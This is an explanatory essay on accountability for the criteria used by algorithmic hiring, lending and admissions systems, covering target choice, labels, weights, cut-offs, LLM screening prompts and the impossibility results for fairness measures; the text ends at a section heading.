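# Who is accountable for the criteria in algorithmic hiring, lending and admissions

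## What are these systems, and what does accountability for their criteria mean?

Algorithmic hiring, lending and admissions systems are programs that score, rank or screen people who apply for a job, a loan or a university place. The program takes information the applicant supplied, such as a CV, an income or a school transcript, often adds data from elsewhere, and produces a score. A score here means any number, rank or label that the decision relies on. Some scores follow rules that a person wrote. Others come from machine learning, where the program finds patterns in the records of past applicants and applies them to new ones.

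A score depends on criteria, the standards by which one applicant counts as better than another. Some criteria are written down, such as an employer's requirement for a nursing licence. Others are implied by a model's target, the outcome it learns to predict. If the target is staying two years in the job, the model scores likely stayers as better applicants, even if nobody at the company ever argued that they are. Choosing the target is a value choice as well as a technical one, and so is choosing the cut-off, the score below which the institution refuses an applicant or stops considering them.

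The vendor builds or sells the tool. The institution (the employer, lender or university) sets it up and acts on its output, and an institution that builds its own tool is both vendor and user. The regulator limits what both may do. The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the institution the "deployer". The applicant has none of these roles and usually knows the least about the tool. According to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*, many of the largest US employers run applicants through one platform or another, often without disclosing that an algorithm did the first round of screening.

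### From form to refusal

In an invented but ordinary case, a graduate applies for a trainee post at a large insurer, along with 399 other people. Her CV shows an eight-month gap, when she was looking after a parent.

The graduate states on an online form whether she has a degree and the right to work in the country. A "no" to either would end her application immediately, but she passes. This step is filtering, and it needs no machine learning. In the next step, ranking, a model compares her CV with the job description and with the records of people the insurer hired before, gives her 61 points out of 100, and places her 212th. The system then makes a recommendation by labelling the top 40 applicants "strong match". A recruiter opens those 40 files and picks 20 people to interview, but nobody opens the graduate's file. Two weeks later the system sends a refusal to everyone who wasn't invited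 to interview.

The recruiter made the decision for the 40 people whose files she read, but the ranking determined the outcome for the other 360, even though she would say that the decision was hers. Whether a score is advice or a decision therefore depends more on how people use it than on how the vendor describes it. The difference matters in law. Rejected applicants are suing the vendor Workday for discrimination, and Workday maintains that its tools "do not make hiring decisions".

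Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automated hiring tools. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers tended to use the tools early, before any direct human contact, for tasks such as scoring and ranking CVs. Its *Recruitment rewired* mainly concludes that many of these employers are probably relying on solely automated decisions, though most of them believed they were not. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, attributes the mistake to an assumption that a recruiter's glance at a shortlist is enough human involvement, when the test is whether a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome can really influence it beforehand. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not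 give a rate for British employers overall, but it does show how easily a firm can misdescribe its own process.

A score can enter a loan or admissions decision at the same points. A lender might automatically refuse everyone below a cut-off and send only borderline cases to a member of staff, while a university might use a score to order the files its readers go through. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses a loan applicant facing an automatic refusal and notes that a program can only process the kinds of data it was built to receive. The graduate has the same problem, because the insurer's form has no box in which to explain the eight months. A human reader could have taken the explanation into account, but the post also notes that human discretion can hurt an applicant through error or prejudice, and that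 software trained on past decisions can inherit the prejudice.

### How common the tools are, and what is at stake

In December 2025, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in the United States. Thirty-nine per cent worked in organisations that had adopted AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% reported it in recruiting. The 27% figure overstates how many use AI to score applicants, because common recruiting uses also include writing job postings and scheduling interviews, according to a separate SHRM article. Sixty per cent of the largest organisations had AI in human resources, against 33% of small ones. Large employers presumably receive more applications each, so the share of applicants who encounter such a tool is probably higher than the share of employers that use one.

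Surveys of hiring managers give much higher figures, but the figures vary widely. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by a CV-writing company in which only 6% said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and a further 19% said it screens some out under rules set by humans. In WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human looks at them. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, since screening applicants with a simple right-to-work question could count as automatic rejection. The gap is too wide to quote either figure with confidence.

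In lending, the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2025) lists assessing creditworthiness and assigning credit scores to individuals among the uses of AI in banking. The expected benefits are accuracy and predictive power.

Hiring, lending and admissions systems decide who gets scarce opportunities, so more depends on them than on most software that sorts people, such as ad targeting. In Ireland, about one job application in 20 leads to an interview, and AI filtering rejects the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). When there are too few places for everyone, a refusal is not evidence of a mistake, and an employer can nearly always point to a stronger candidate. Lending differs a little because a bank with money to lend can approve everyone above its cut-off, so a refused borrower has missed a threshold more than lost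 to a rival. A first job, a mortgage or a degree also shapes a person's income for years, and where many institutions buy from one vendor, they can repeatedly reject the same person on the same criterion.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an organisation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the government of the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that an observer could check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

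The forum has to be a particular person or body, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist, but it need not be the actor's boss. The actor's duty to the forum may be formal or informal. The actor must justify its conduct as well as disclose it, so the insurer would have to admit that a gap in a CV lowers a score and explain why it should. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but may still obtain redress.

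On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If the insurer publishes a web page listing the factors in its model, anyone can read it, but nobody in particular has the job of questioning the insurer, and the insurer faces no consequences if its reasons are poor. If the insurer instead consulted student groups before choosing the factors, Bovens would call that participation, because accountability concerns past conduct. He distinguishes accountability from control on similar grounds. A regulator that bans a criterion is controlling employers, but it holds them to account only once they have to explain themselves to it.

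Legal liability and accountability overlap but are not the same. Courts are one of five kinds of forum in Bovens's scheme, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. He thinks legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed standards. But a company can pay to settle a lawsuit without explaining anything. A party can also be held liable for reasons other than its conduct. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which applies Bovens's definition to machine learning, notes that the law may pick out an actor for its wealth, its ability to give explanations or its place in a hierarchy.

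Moral blame is a separate notion. On the account that Cooper and colleagues take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and what they did was faulty. They argue that someone who is to blame should nearly always have to answer for the harm. But a person can also have to answer for something without being to blame. A head of recruitment, for example, may have to answer to a regulator for a tool that her predecessor bought and that she has run with care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* shows that philosophers still dispute how to separate these notions. For the question of who answers for hiring criteria, Bovens's version of accountability has a practical advantage, because one can go through it part by part and see what is missing.

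The graduate can write to the insurer and ask, but she cannot make it answer adequately or penalise it. To have a forum in Bovens's sense, she needs a court, a regulator or perhaps a newspaper to take up her case. Bovens was writing about public bodies, which routinely answer to parliaments and audit offices, so a private employer or vendor will usually face fewer forums than they do.

### Many hands

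Suppose a regulator asks why the graduate came 212th. The recruiter explains that she read the files at the top of her screen. Her manager had fixed the number of interviews. Somebody in the IT department had left the vendor's default settings on. The vendor's engineers had trained the model on the insurer's past hires, starting from another company's general-purpose language model. Each of these people can truthfully explain their own part, but none of them chose to count eight months of caring against a trainee.

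This is the problem of many hands, for which Bovens cites Dennis Thompson's 1980 work on public officials. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and returned to it as one of Cooper's co-authors. Her original analysis found the problem at several levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts, and the finished system depends on other systems, and sometimes on hardware, that may fail independently. As a result, the people closest to a harm often did not make the decisions behind it.

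Machine learning increases the number of people involved. In the process Cooper and colleagues describe, one group turns a business problem into something a model can learn and assembles the data, another chooses the type of model, developers train many versions and keep the "best" by whatever measure they have adopted, and yet another group monitors the model in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow during model selection. Ready-made models involve still more people, since their makers design them for general purposes and cannot foresee each use, while the firms that adopt them may never examine what went into them. It can even be unclear who is owed an explanation. If a model makes more errors for one group, the explanation might be owed to the whole group, because all its members ran the higher risk, or only to the member who lost a job because of an error.

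Nissenbaum's other barriers weaken accountability further. Developers can dismiss harmful errors as unavoidable "bugs", staff can blame the computer, and software companies can disclaim liability in their terms of service while keeping ownership of the software. Having a human at the end of the process does not guarantee accountability. *Who, Me?* (2026), an opinion piece in the higher-education publication The EDU Ledger, argues that institutions can pass blame along a complex workflow even when people remain in the loop.

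Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through borrowed models "an addressable technical challenge". Bovens describes how courts and regulators already simplify the problem by holding the organisation to account as a single actor and leaving it to sort out individual responsibility internally. This works well within one company, but less well between an insurer and its vendor, which are separate companies joined by a contract and can each blame the other.

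One could also fairly object that talk of many hands excuses the institution too easily. The insurer could have ignored the ranking, read more files or bought nothing, so in that sense it controlled the result. But it may not have controlled, or even known, the criterion inside the ranking, and a forum that wants the criterion justified needs an actor who knows what it is.

### Different complaints about a score

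People who object to a score may mean that it was inaccurate, that it treated their group worse than others, or that it relied on a criterion nobody should use. Public debate often confuses these complaints, but they require different evidence, and any one of them can be valid when the other two are not.

A score is accurate if it predicts its target. The insurer can check whether its high scorers did stay two years, though it never learns how long the people it refused would have stayed. Even a good result is little help in judging whether one person's score was right. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they had predicted. A vendor could give the graduate the same explanation for a wrong score.

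Fairness between groups concerns whether the tool refuses women, older people or members of an ethnic minority more often than others, or makes more mistakes about them. People disagree about which comparison to use. A tool can be fair between groups without being accurate, as a lottery would be, because it would treat groups alike on average but predict nothing.

Another question is whether the criterion was a proper one to use at all. Cooper and colleagues give the example of models that claim to identify criminals or infer sexual orientation from physical characteristics. Even if such a model does better than chance, the conclusions drawn from it are unsound if its premise is false. People can also object to a criterion that doesn't rest on a false premise. If a university ranked applicants by how much money they were likely to donate as alumni, many people would say that this is no reason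 to give someone a place, even if the predictions were excellent and admission rates were equal across every group.

The gap in the graduate's CV could be a criterion of that sort. Perhaps people with such gaps do leave sooner, and perhaps the pattern holds equally for men and women. The insurer could then justify the criterion on accuracy and fairness, but it would still owe a reason why time spent caring for a parent should count against a trainee. More data on who stays and who leaves will not supply that reason. The insurer may reply that it owes nobody a reason, because a private firm can hire on any ground the law does not forbid. The dispute would then be about what the law forbids and who has to prove it.

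## Where in a scoring system are the value choices made?

The criterion that counted against the graduate entered the insurer's ranking through smaller choices: what the model should predict, which past employees' data to train it on, which facts about an applicant it could use, how much weight to give each fact, and how many files the recruiter would open. The people who make these choices may not think of them as setting a hiring standard.

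### Choosing what to predict

Employers want good employees and lenders want creditworthy borrowers, but no database records either quality, so somebody has to choose a recorded outcome as the target. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that models built this way can discriminate without anyone intending it, which makes the source of the problem hard to find and hard to explain to a court. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job-discrimination law, explains that data mining estimates whatever the employer has subjectively defined as "good" rather than assessing it objectively. Reasonable people will define it differently, and some definitions will exclude more women, older people or members of minorities than others.

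In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow the distinction between a construct and its operationalisation from the social sciences. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. An operationalisation is what they measure instead, such as the change in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between the two, and that researchers who treat them as the same thing will not notice the mismatch.

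In lending, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of measuring "creditworthiness" by the predicted chance of a missed payment. That target counts a borrower who misses one payment during a strike and then repays in full as a failure, though the bank may well have made money on the loan. A bank that predicted its total loss would rank the same people differently. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this kind of mismatch among the recurring shortcomings of systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them.

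It is harder to find out how a company arrives at its target. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on the six months one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

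Some staff judged the quality of a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on financeability, meaning that a lead was good if the dealer could finance that person. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the data scientists had too little data for matching. The analysts knew that dealers relied heavily on credit scores, so the teams tried to predict those instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped between suppliers. The analysts suggested a single split at 500 because market analysis and word of mouth indicated that approval was much more likely above that figure, and a good lead came to mean a person with a credit score above 500.

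Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each proxy solved a practical problem but also changed who stood to gain. Matching gave most people some chance of reaching a dealer, though the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. The split at 500 might have kept people below it from ever reaching a dealer, but dealers might have considered some people unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas don't think either option is obviously better. They report that the teams never explicitly debated the ethics of their system, and that data, cost and business requirements shaped the target far more than anyone's moral views.

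CarCorp halted the project because the models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500. The case therefore shows how a target formed at one company, which sold leads and made no loans, but it cannot show how the target would have affected borrowers. Some evidence suggests that the pattern is more general. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage* and found that they, too, built targets from whatever data they had. They wanted a target to be valid, but also to be simple, easy to predict and portable, and to require few resources. When one candidate target proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. An institution can therefore end up with a criterion partly because a model predicts it well.

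In hiring, the vendor and the employer often share the value choices. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) examined the websites of 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments. Fifteen offered assessments they could adapt to the client, and eight built them on data from the client's past and current employees. In practice, the target and the training data were a single choice that depended on where the data came from. So an employer that provides its performance ratings has largely chosen the target, even if no one there thinks of it as a choice.

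The same records can also serve different targets. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each student to enrol. In an example they quote from a journalist, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one needy student and splits it among four wealthier ones who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Over four years it gains $240,000 in tuition. Another university could use similar data to look for the most diverse class that reaches a given graduation rate, and its model might predict its target just as well.

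Outsiders can follow CarCorp's chain of proxies because a researcher was in the office taking notes. A company's own documents may include only the last proxy, the variable the model predicts, without the alternatives staff dropped or their reasons.

### Labels from past decisions

Once there is a target, the model needs labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases, such as "hired", "defaulted" or "rated above average". It treats these labels as correct. Barocas and Selbst told the commission about an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on that employer's hiring decisions may learn to reject them too. If managers have marked down disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, the model learns to predict worse performance for disabled workers.

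Labels differ in how much they depend on opinion. "Defaulted" is mostly a fact about payments, while "hired" records the employer's own earlier choice and "rated above average" depends on one manager's view. Even a factual label covers only the people the institution accepted, who may include too few people from some groups. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a job in which only a few older employees excel, and their backgrounds differ from those of the successful younger employees. The model will probably score the younger employees' backgrounds more highly because it has many more examples of them.

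Ordinary testing does not catch bad labels. As Passi and Barocas explain, developers usually test a model on records from the same process as the training data, so high accuracy means that the model agrees with the labels, whether or not they are right. Correcting the labels is also difficult, because nobody has the data it would require. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that one would need to know what an objective assessment would have been, or how somebody would have performed in a workplace that did not discriminate.

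Managers and loan officers made these choices in earlier years, without knowing that they were setting criteria for software. Their decisions are on file, but a personnel file can contain a rating of three out of five with no explanation, and the data scientist who later uses that rating as a label cannot recover the reason for it.

### What the model can know about an applicant

The features are the facts about each applicant that the model can use, and leaving a fact out can matter as much as putting one in. Barocas and Selbst give the example of university reputation, which employers weigh heavily although it may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates. Employers can get better information about skills, but it costs more than reading the name of a university on a CV. An employer who relies on reputation instead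 will overlook capable people, and more of them in some groups than in others.

A feature can also be informative and still objectionable. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would leave, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are segregated by race, so distance can act as a proxy for race. Other companies kept using distance to predict which employees would leave. Barocas and Selbst admit that no obvious rule settles such cases, because nobody has fixed how closely a feature may track a protected trait, or how useful it has to be to justify using it.

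Even a feature that seems as simple as income rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach describe the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's income over a rolling month. A claimant who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would then lose benefit. A lender that reads income from bank statements could make the same error, which would mostly affect people with irregular paydays.

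Data scientists usually pick the features, within limits that others set. At CarCorp, federal credit law barred the company from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent, and the team decided not to buy an outside dataset because it could not tell beforehand whether the data would help. The finished software contains a list of the features it uses, but normally not of those the team considered and left out. The insurer's form has an omission of that kind, since it has no box for explaining a gap.

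### How much each thing counts

Some weights in a score come from training, which adjusts the weight on each feature so that the model predicts the target as well as it can. If people with gaps in their CVs left sooner in the past, a gap will lower the prediction, even though nobody chose to penalize gaps. People set other weights themselves when they combine several targets into one score. Guerdan and colleagues found data scientists doing this to capture more than one goal.

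Suppose an employer has two sales posts and four applicants. One model predicts each applicant's sales on a scale of 0 to 100, and another predicts the chance that the applicant will stay two years. The employer then takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

| Applicant | Predicted sales | Chance of staying | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on sales, 30% on staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
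| A | 90 | 40% | 65 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 50% | 65 | 71 |
| C | 60 | 80% | 70 | 66 |
| D | 50 | 90% | 70 | 62 |

The employer hires C and D if the weights are equal, but A and B if sales gets 70% of the weight. The predictions are the same in both cases, so making them more accurate could not show which pair is right. Small changes in the weights can also change who is hired. With 55% on sales the employer still hires C and D, but with 61% it hires neither.

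The employer might try to avoid picking weights by multiplying the two numbers, reasoning that a salesperson who leaves sells nothing. That gives A 36, B 40, C 48 and D 45, so C and D win again, but only because the formula gives no value to the sales of someone who leaves after 18 months. A more careful employer could estimate the cost of replacing a leaver and convert everything into money. For many firms this would be a better way to set the weights than guessing, but it still rests on a decision that only the employer's money should count.

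Under the standards reproduced in the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), a developer who weights test items differently should document the rationale and the process. If the weights come from data, the sample should be large and representative. But these are professional norms for tests, and a vendor whose software ranks CVs may not see itself as a test developer. A product manager at the vendor or an analyst at the employer could choose the weights, such as 50/50 or 70/30, and the only record may be a line in a settings file.

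### Where to draw the line

A cut-off turns a score into a refusal. Suppose that a lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £4,500 on one that goes bad. It breaks even on applicants with a 10% chance of default, so it refuses everyone above that. This calculation leaves out the cost to applicants who are refused but would have repaid. If the lender counted that cost as another £500 each, the cut-off would rise to about 18%. How much that cost should count is a value choice that can't be derived from the model's predictions.

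In hiring, the cut-off often depends on capacity. With twice as many recruiters, the insurer might have set its cut-off at the top 80 instead of the top 40. The graduate ranked 212th would still have missed it, but the result would have changed for 40 other people, who had no idea that the insurer's staffing was a criterion. CarCorp's 500, by contrast, was chosen for convenience, because a two-way split spared the data scientist from reconciling overlapping ranges.

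NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), teaching material from the National Council on Measurement in Education, reproduces professional standards for setting cut scores. Under these standards, developers should clearly document the rationale and procedures behind a cut score and, where feasible, base it on sound data about how test performance relates to relevant criteria. An employer could honestly give as its rationale that it can interview only 20 people. Documenting this would at least acknowledge that the other applicants were excluded because interview places were limited, not because they failed to meet a standard.

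### Prompts and job descriptions

An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose language model may never choose a target or train a model. It gives the model the CVs, a job description and a prompt (instructions in ordinary language). Many of the choices once made in training are now made in writing that text.

*ConFit v3* (2026), a paper on matching CVs to jobs, reproduces a prompt of this sort. The prompt has the model check each candidate against every mandatory criterion in the job description, including degrees, licences and technical skills. Under its "critical rule", the more mandatory criteria a candidate fails, the worse the match. Taken literally, this rule gives every requirement equal weight. If the job description lists both as mandatory, lacking a nursing licence counts no more against a nurse than never having used the hospital's scheduling software. Job descriptions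 have always contained loose wish lists, which a human reader could discount, but under such a prompt each item lowers the rank of candidates who don't meet it. A manager who adds "continuous work history" to an advertisement therefore lowers the graduate's rank.

The prompt writer, probably at the vendor, and the manager who wrote the job description share the choice at this step. The record could be better than at any earlier step, because the prompt is readable and a company can save a dated copy. But the prompt does not fully determine the ranking. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether any measurement is valid and whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same questions to language models used as judges. For hiring, the answers so far are mixed.

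Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created candidates with known levels of competence and wrote several resumes for each, varying the wording, structure and polish but not the qualifications. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that best identified the stronger candidate, still reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates when only the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small open models from 2024, far less capable than those a vendor can now buy, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current tools.

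Newer work still finds the problem. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models and found that all of them picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. With two of the models, a stronger CV that came first lost more often than it won. Developers know about order effects, and the baseline prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes an instruction not to favour a candidate for appearing first. The four models tested in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the second CV instead. No developer chose that preference, and someone reading the prompt would not guess that it exists.

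*Can AI Judge You?* also found that the same score means different things from different models. If a vendor replaces the model behind its product and the employer keeps its cut-off at 70, the standard for applicants may change even though the prompt and job description stay the same. The paper recommends that hiring teams calibrate such tools on their own job profiles, perhaps with a small pilot study. The employer would then have to write down which candidates it expected the tool to select, which would create a record that is otherwise missing.

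### Why no score passes every fairness test

An institution that requires a score to be fair between groups must still choose a measure of fairness, because when base rates differ a score generally cannot satisfy all of them. This result comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that given the different reoffending rates in the data (51% and 39%), an equally reliable rating had to produce unequal errors.

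The proof is short. For a lender that refuses everyone whom its score marks as a likely defaulter, it needs four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would in fact have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves by mistake.
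- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses by mistake.

Chouldechova's identity connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting applicants. In a group of N applicants, pN would default, and the lender refuses pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each defaulter it refuses, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers. Multiplying these gives the number of good payers refused, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N good payers in the group gives the FPR.

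For example, a lender might score two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 10% and 20%. Refusals are equally reliable in both groups, because half of the borrowers refused would have defaulted (a PPV of 0.5). The lender also misses the same share of defaulters in each group, 40% (an FNR of 0.4).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
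| Good payers refused | 60 | 120 |
| All good payers | 900 | 800 |
| Share of good payers refused | 6.7% | 15% |

A reliable borrower in the second group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in the first, even though refusals are equally reliable in both groups. Yet the approval rates, 88% and 76%, are close enough to satisfy the four-fifths ratio from US employment law. The lender could cut the second group's wrongful refusal rate from 15% to 6.7% without changing the share of its refusals that are correct, but it would then catch only 53 of that group's 200 defaulters, about 27%, against 60% in the first group. Or it could keep catching 60% and refuse fewer good payers, in which case about 69% of the people it refused in the second group would be real defaulters, against half in the first. People in the first group could then complain that the lender refuses them on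 weaker evidence.

If a better model raised PPV to 0.8 in both groups, the lender would wrongly refuse far fewer people, 1.7% of good payers in the first group and 3.8% in the second. The gap in percentage points would shrink, but good payers in the second group would still face 2.25 times the risk. The identity does not prove that a particular lender's gap is unavoidable, because another model with similar accuracy may have a smaller one. This is why some lenders search for less discriminatory models.

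Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities, before anyone applies a cut-off. They set three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that about 20% of borrowers with a score of 20% default, whichever group they belong to. Borrowers who default should have the same average score in both groups, and so should borrowers who repay. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same default rate.

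To see why, let p be a group's base rate of default, y the average score of defaulters and x the average score of good payers, with x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the model predicts perfectly who will default. If the base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone that rate as their score, but this is no use to a lender. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that approximately meeting the conditions requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates.

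Base rates depend on the earlier choices. Two groups can differ in missed payments but hardly differ in total losses, or differ in managers' ratings but not in sales. A lender that changes its target may therefore reduce the conflict or make it worse. An institution that reports a difference in base rates as a plain fact about the groups has not explained why it measured that outcome or how well the labels recorded it.

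### Are these questions for experts?

Data scientists might reply that targets, weights and error rates are technical matters that other people would handle badly. They are partly right. It took technical work to discover that CarCorp's models could not separate people just above 500 from people just below, and an untrained committee could easily demand two kinds of equality that the theorem shows cannot both be met. Experts can also explain what each choice would do, which nobody can judge from the formula alone.

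In their own publications, technical experts do not claim that the value choices in a scoring system are theirs alone to make. The *Cut Scores Primer* from ETS, one of the largest American testing organisations, describes setting a cut score on a widely used educational test as a judgemental process that requires policymakers and educators as well as measurement professionals. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which of their fairness conditions to give up. Chouldechova also cites estimates of how much worse it is to miss a future offender than to flag a harmless person. They range from 2.6 times to more than 15 times, and would put the cut-off in very different places.

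Jacobs and Wallach distinguish debates about modelling from debates about values. When people agree on what they want to measure but disagree about how, the debate is about modelling. Experts should answer questions of this kind, such as whether 12 or 24 months of payments gives a better estimate of a bank's losses. When people disagree about what creditworthiness or fairness is, the debate is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want that debate conducted openly, because putting it in mathematical form makes it less accessible to the people the system affects. Many actual choices mix the two. CarCorp's cutoff of 500 was partly a finding about dealers and partly a decision to give up on people below it. An expert can supply the finding, but that gives them no special authority over the decision, and who should have that authority is a separate question.

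### Do human judges do the same, less visibly?

A defender of scoring can also point out that people choose criteria all the time. A recruiter who distrusts gaps in CVs is using a target, features and a weight without writing them down. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein observe that human decisions are often opaque to outsiders and may be little clearer to the people who make them. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to human panels that assign risk scores, which face the same conflict between fairness measures as a computer but are probably unaware of it.

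Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, that investigators can rerun it with altered inputs, and that it is a single process rather than a mix of mood, habit and workplace culture. A hiring manager, by contrast, may judge two identical CVs differently before and after lunch, and nobody can rerun those decisions to find out why. *Big Data and Discrimination* makes a similar observation about lending, where a rule built from data on past defaults replaces opaque human behaviour.

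The comparison is largely right for a fixed model but weaker for language models, given what *Can AI Judge You?* found about the order of CVs. Kim and Eisler answer that individual outputs may vary while the patterns across a large population stay stable and testable. Those patterns may be enough to show that a tool disadvantages older applicants as a group, but they do little for an individual applicant whose result was affected by the order of the CVs.

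The reply fails as a defence of any particular criterion. That recruiters have always penalised gaps without saying so is a reason to examine recruiters too, but it does not justify counting gaps. The advantage that Kim and Eisler describe also depends on access. They accept that applicants often do not know that an algorithm was involved, and see only their own result, never the figures for a whole group. The insurer's vendor could delete the gap from the graduate's CV, run the ranking again and see whether she moves up, but she has no way to do that herself.

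## How does hiring use scores, and what do the studies find?

The insurer compared the graduate's CV with a job description and earlier hires. Another employer might have asked her to play online games or talk to a machine, and its criteria would then have entered the score at a different point.

### What the tools look for

The simplest tools compare a CV with a job description. Older ones count shared keywords, so an applicant who writes "bookkeeping" can rank below one who copied "accounts" from the advertisement. Newer ones use a language model to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close they are, which handles synonyms better. Both kinds score applicants against the job description without checking whether people who match it do the job well.

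Other tools, like the insurer's, learn from the records of past applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) mentions an audit of one such tool, which found that the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The paper also notes that LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter rank applicants this way, so a small employer may rely on a model without buying one.

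Applicants assessed by the vendor pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games, and the software records traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on game results. At least 50 current employees in the role serve as examples of what to look for, and random people from the pymetrics database serve as examples of what to avoid. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. Even if the employer picks its best performers, the model learns how they differ from people in general, which may not be how they differ from their weaker colleagues.

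In an AI-led interview, software asks the questions and follows up on the answers. At the vendor micro1, a language model lists skills from the job description, asks the applicant about each one, and rates the applicant on each from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Some other systems hold the conversation but leave the judging to a recruiter. Others score a video of the applicant answering fixed questions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such interviews can reward a style of communication unrelated to the job.

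An employer can also give the application to a general-purpose language model. In one test described below, the prompt instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, but included no criteria for a good candidate. In such cases, the criteria come from the model's training.

### Bias that disappears in the average

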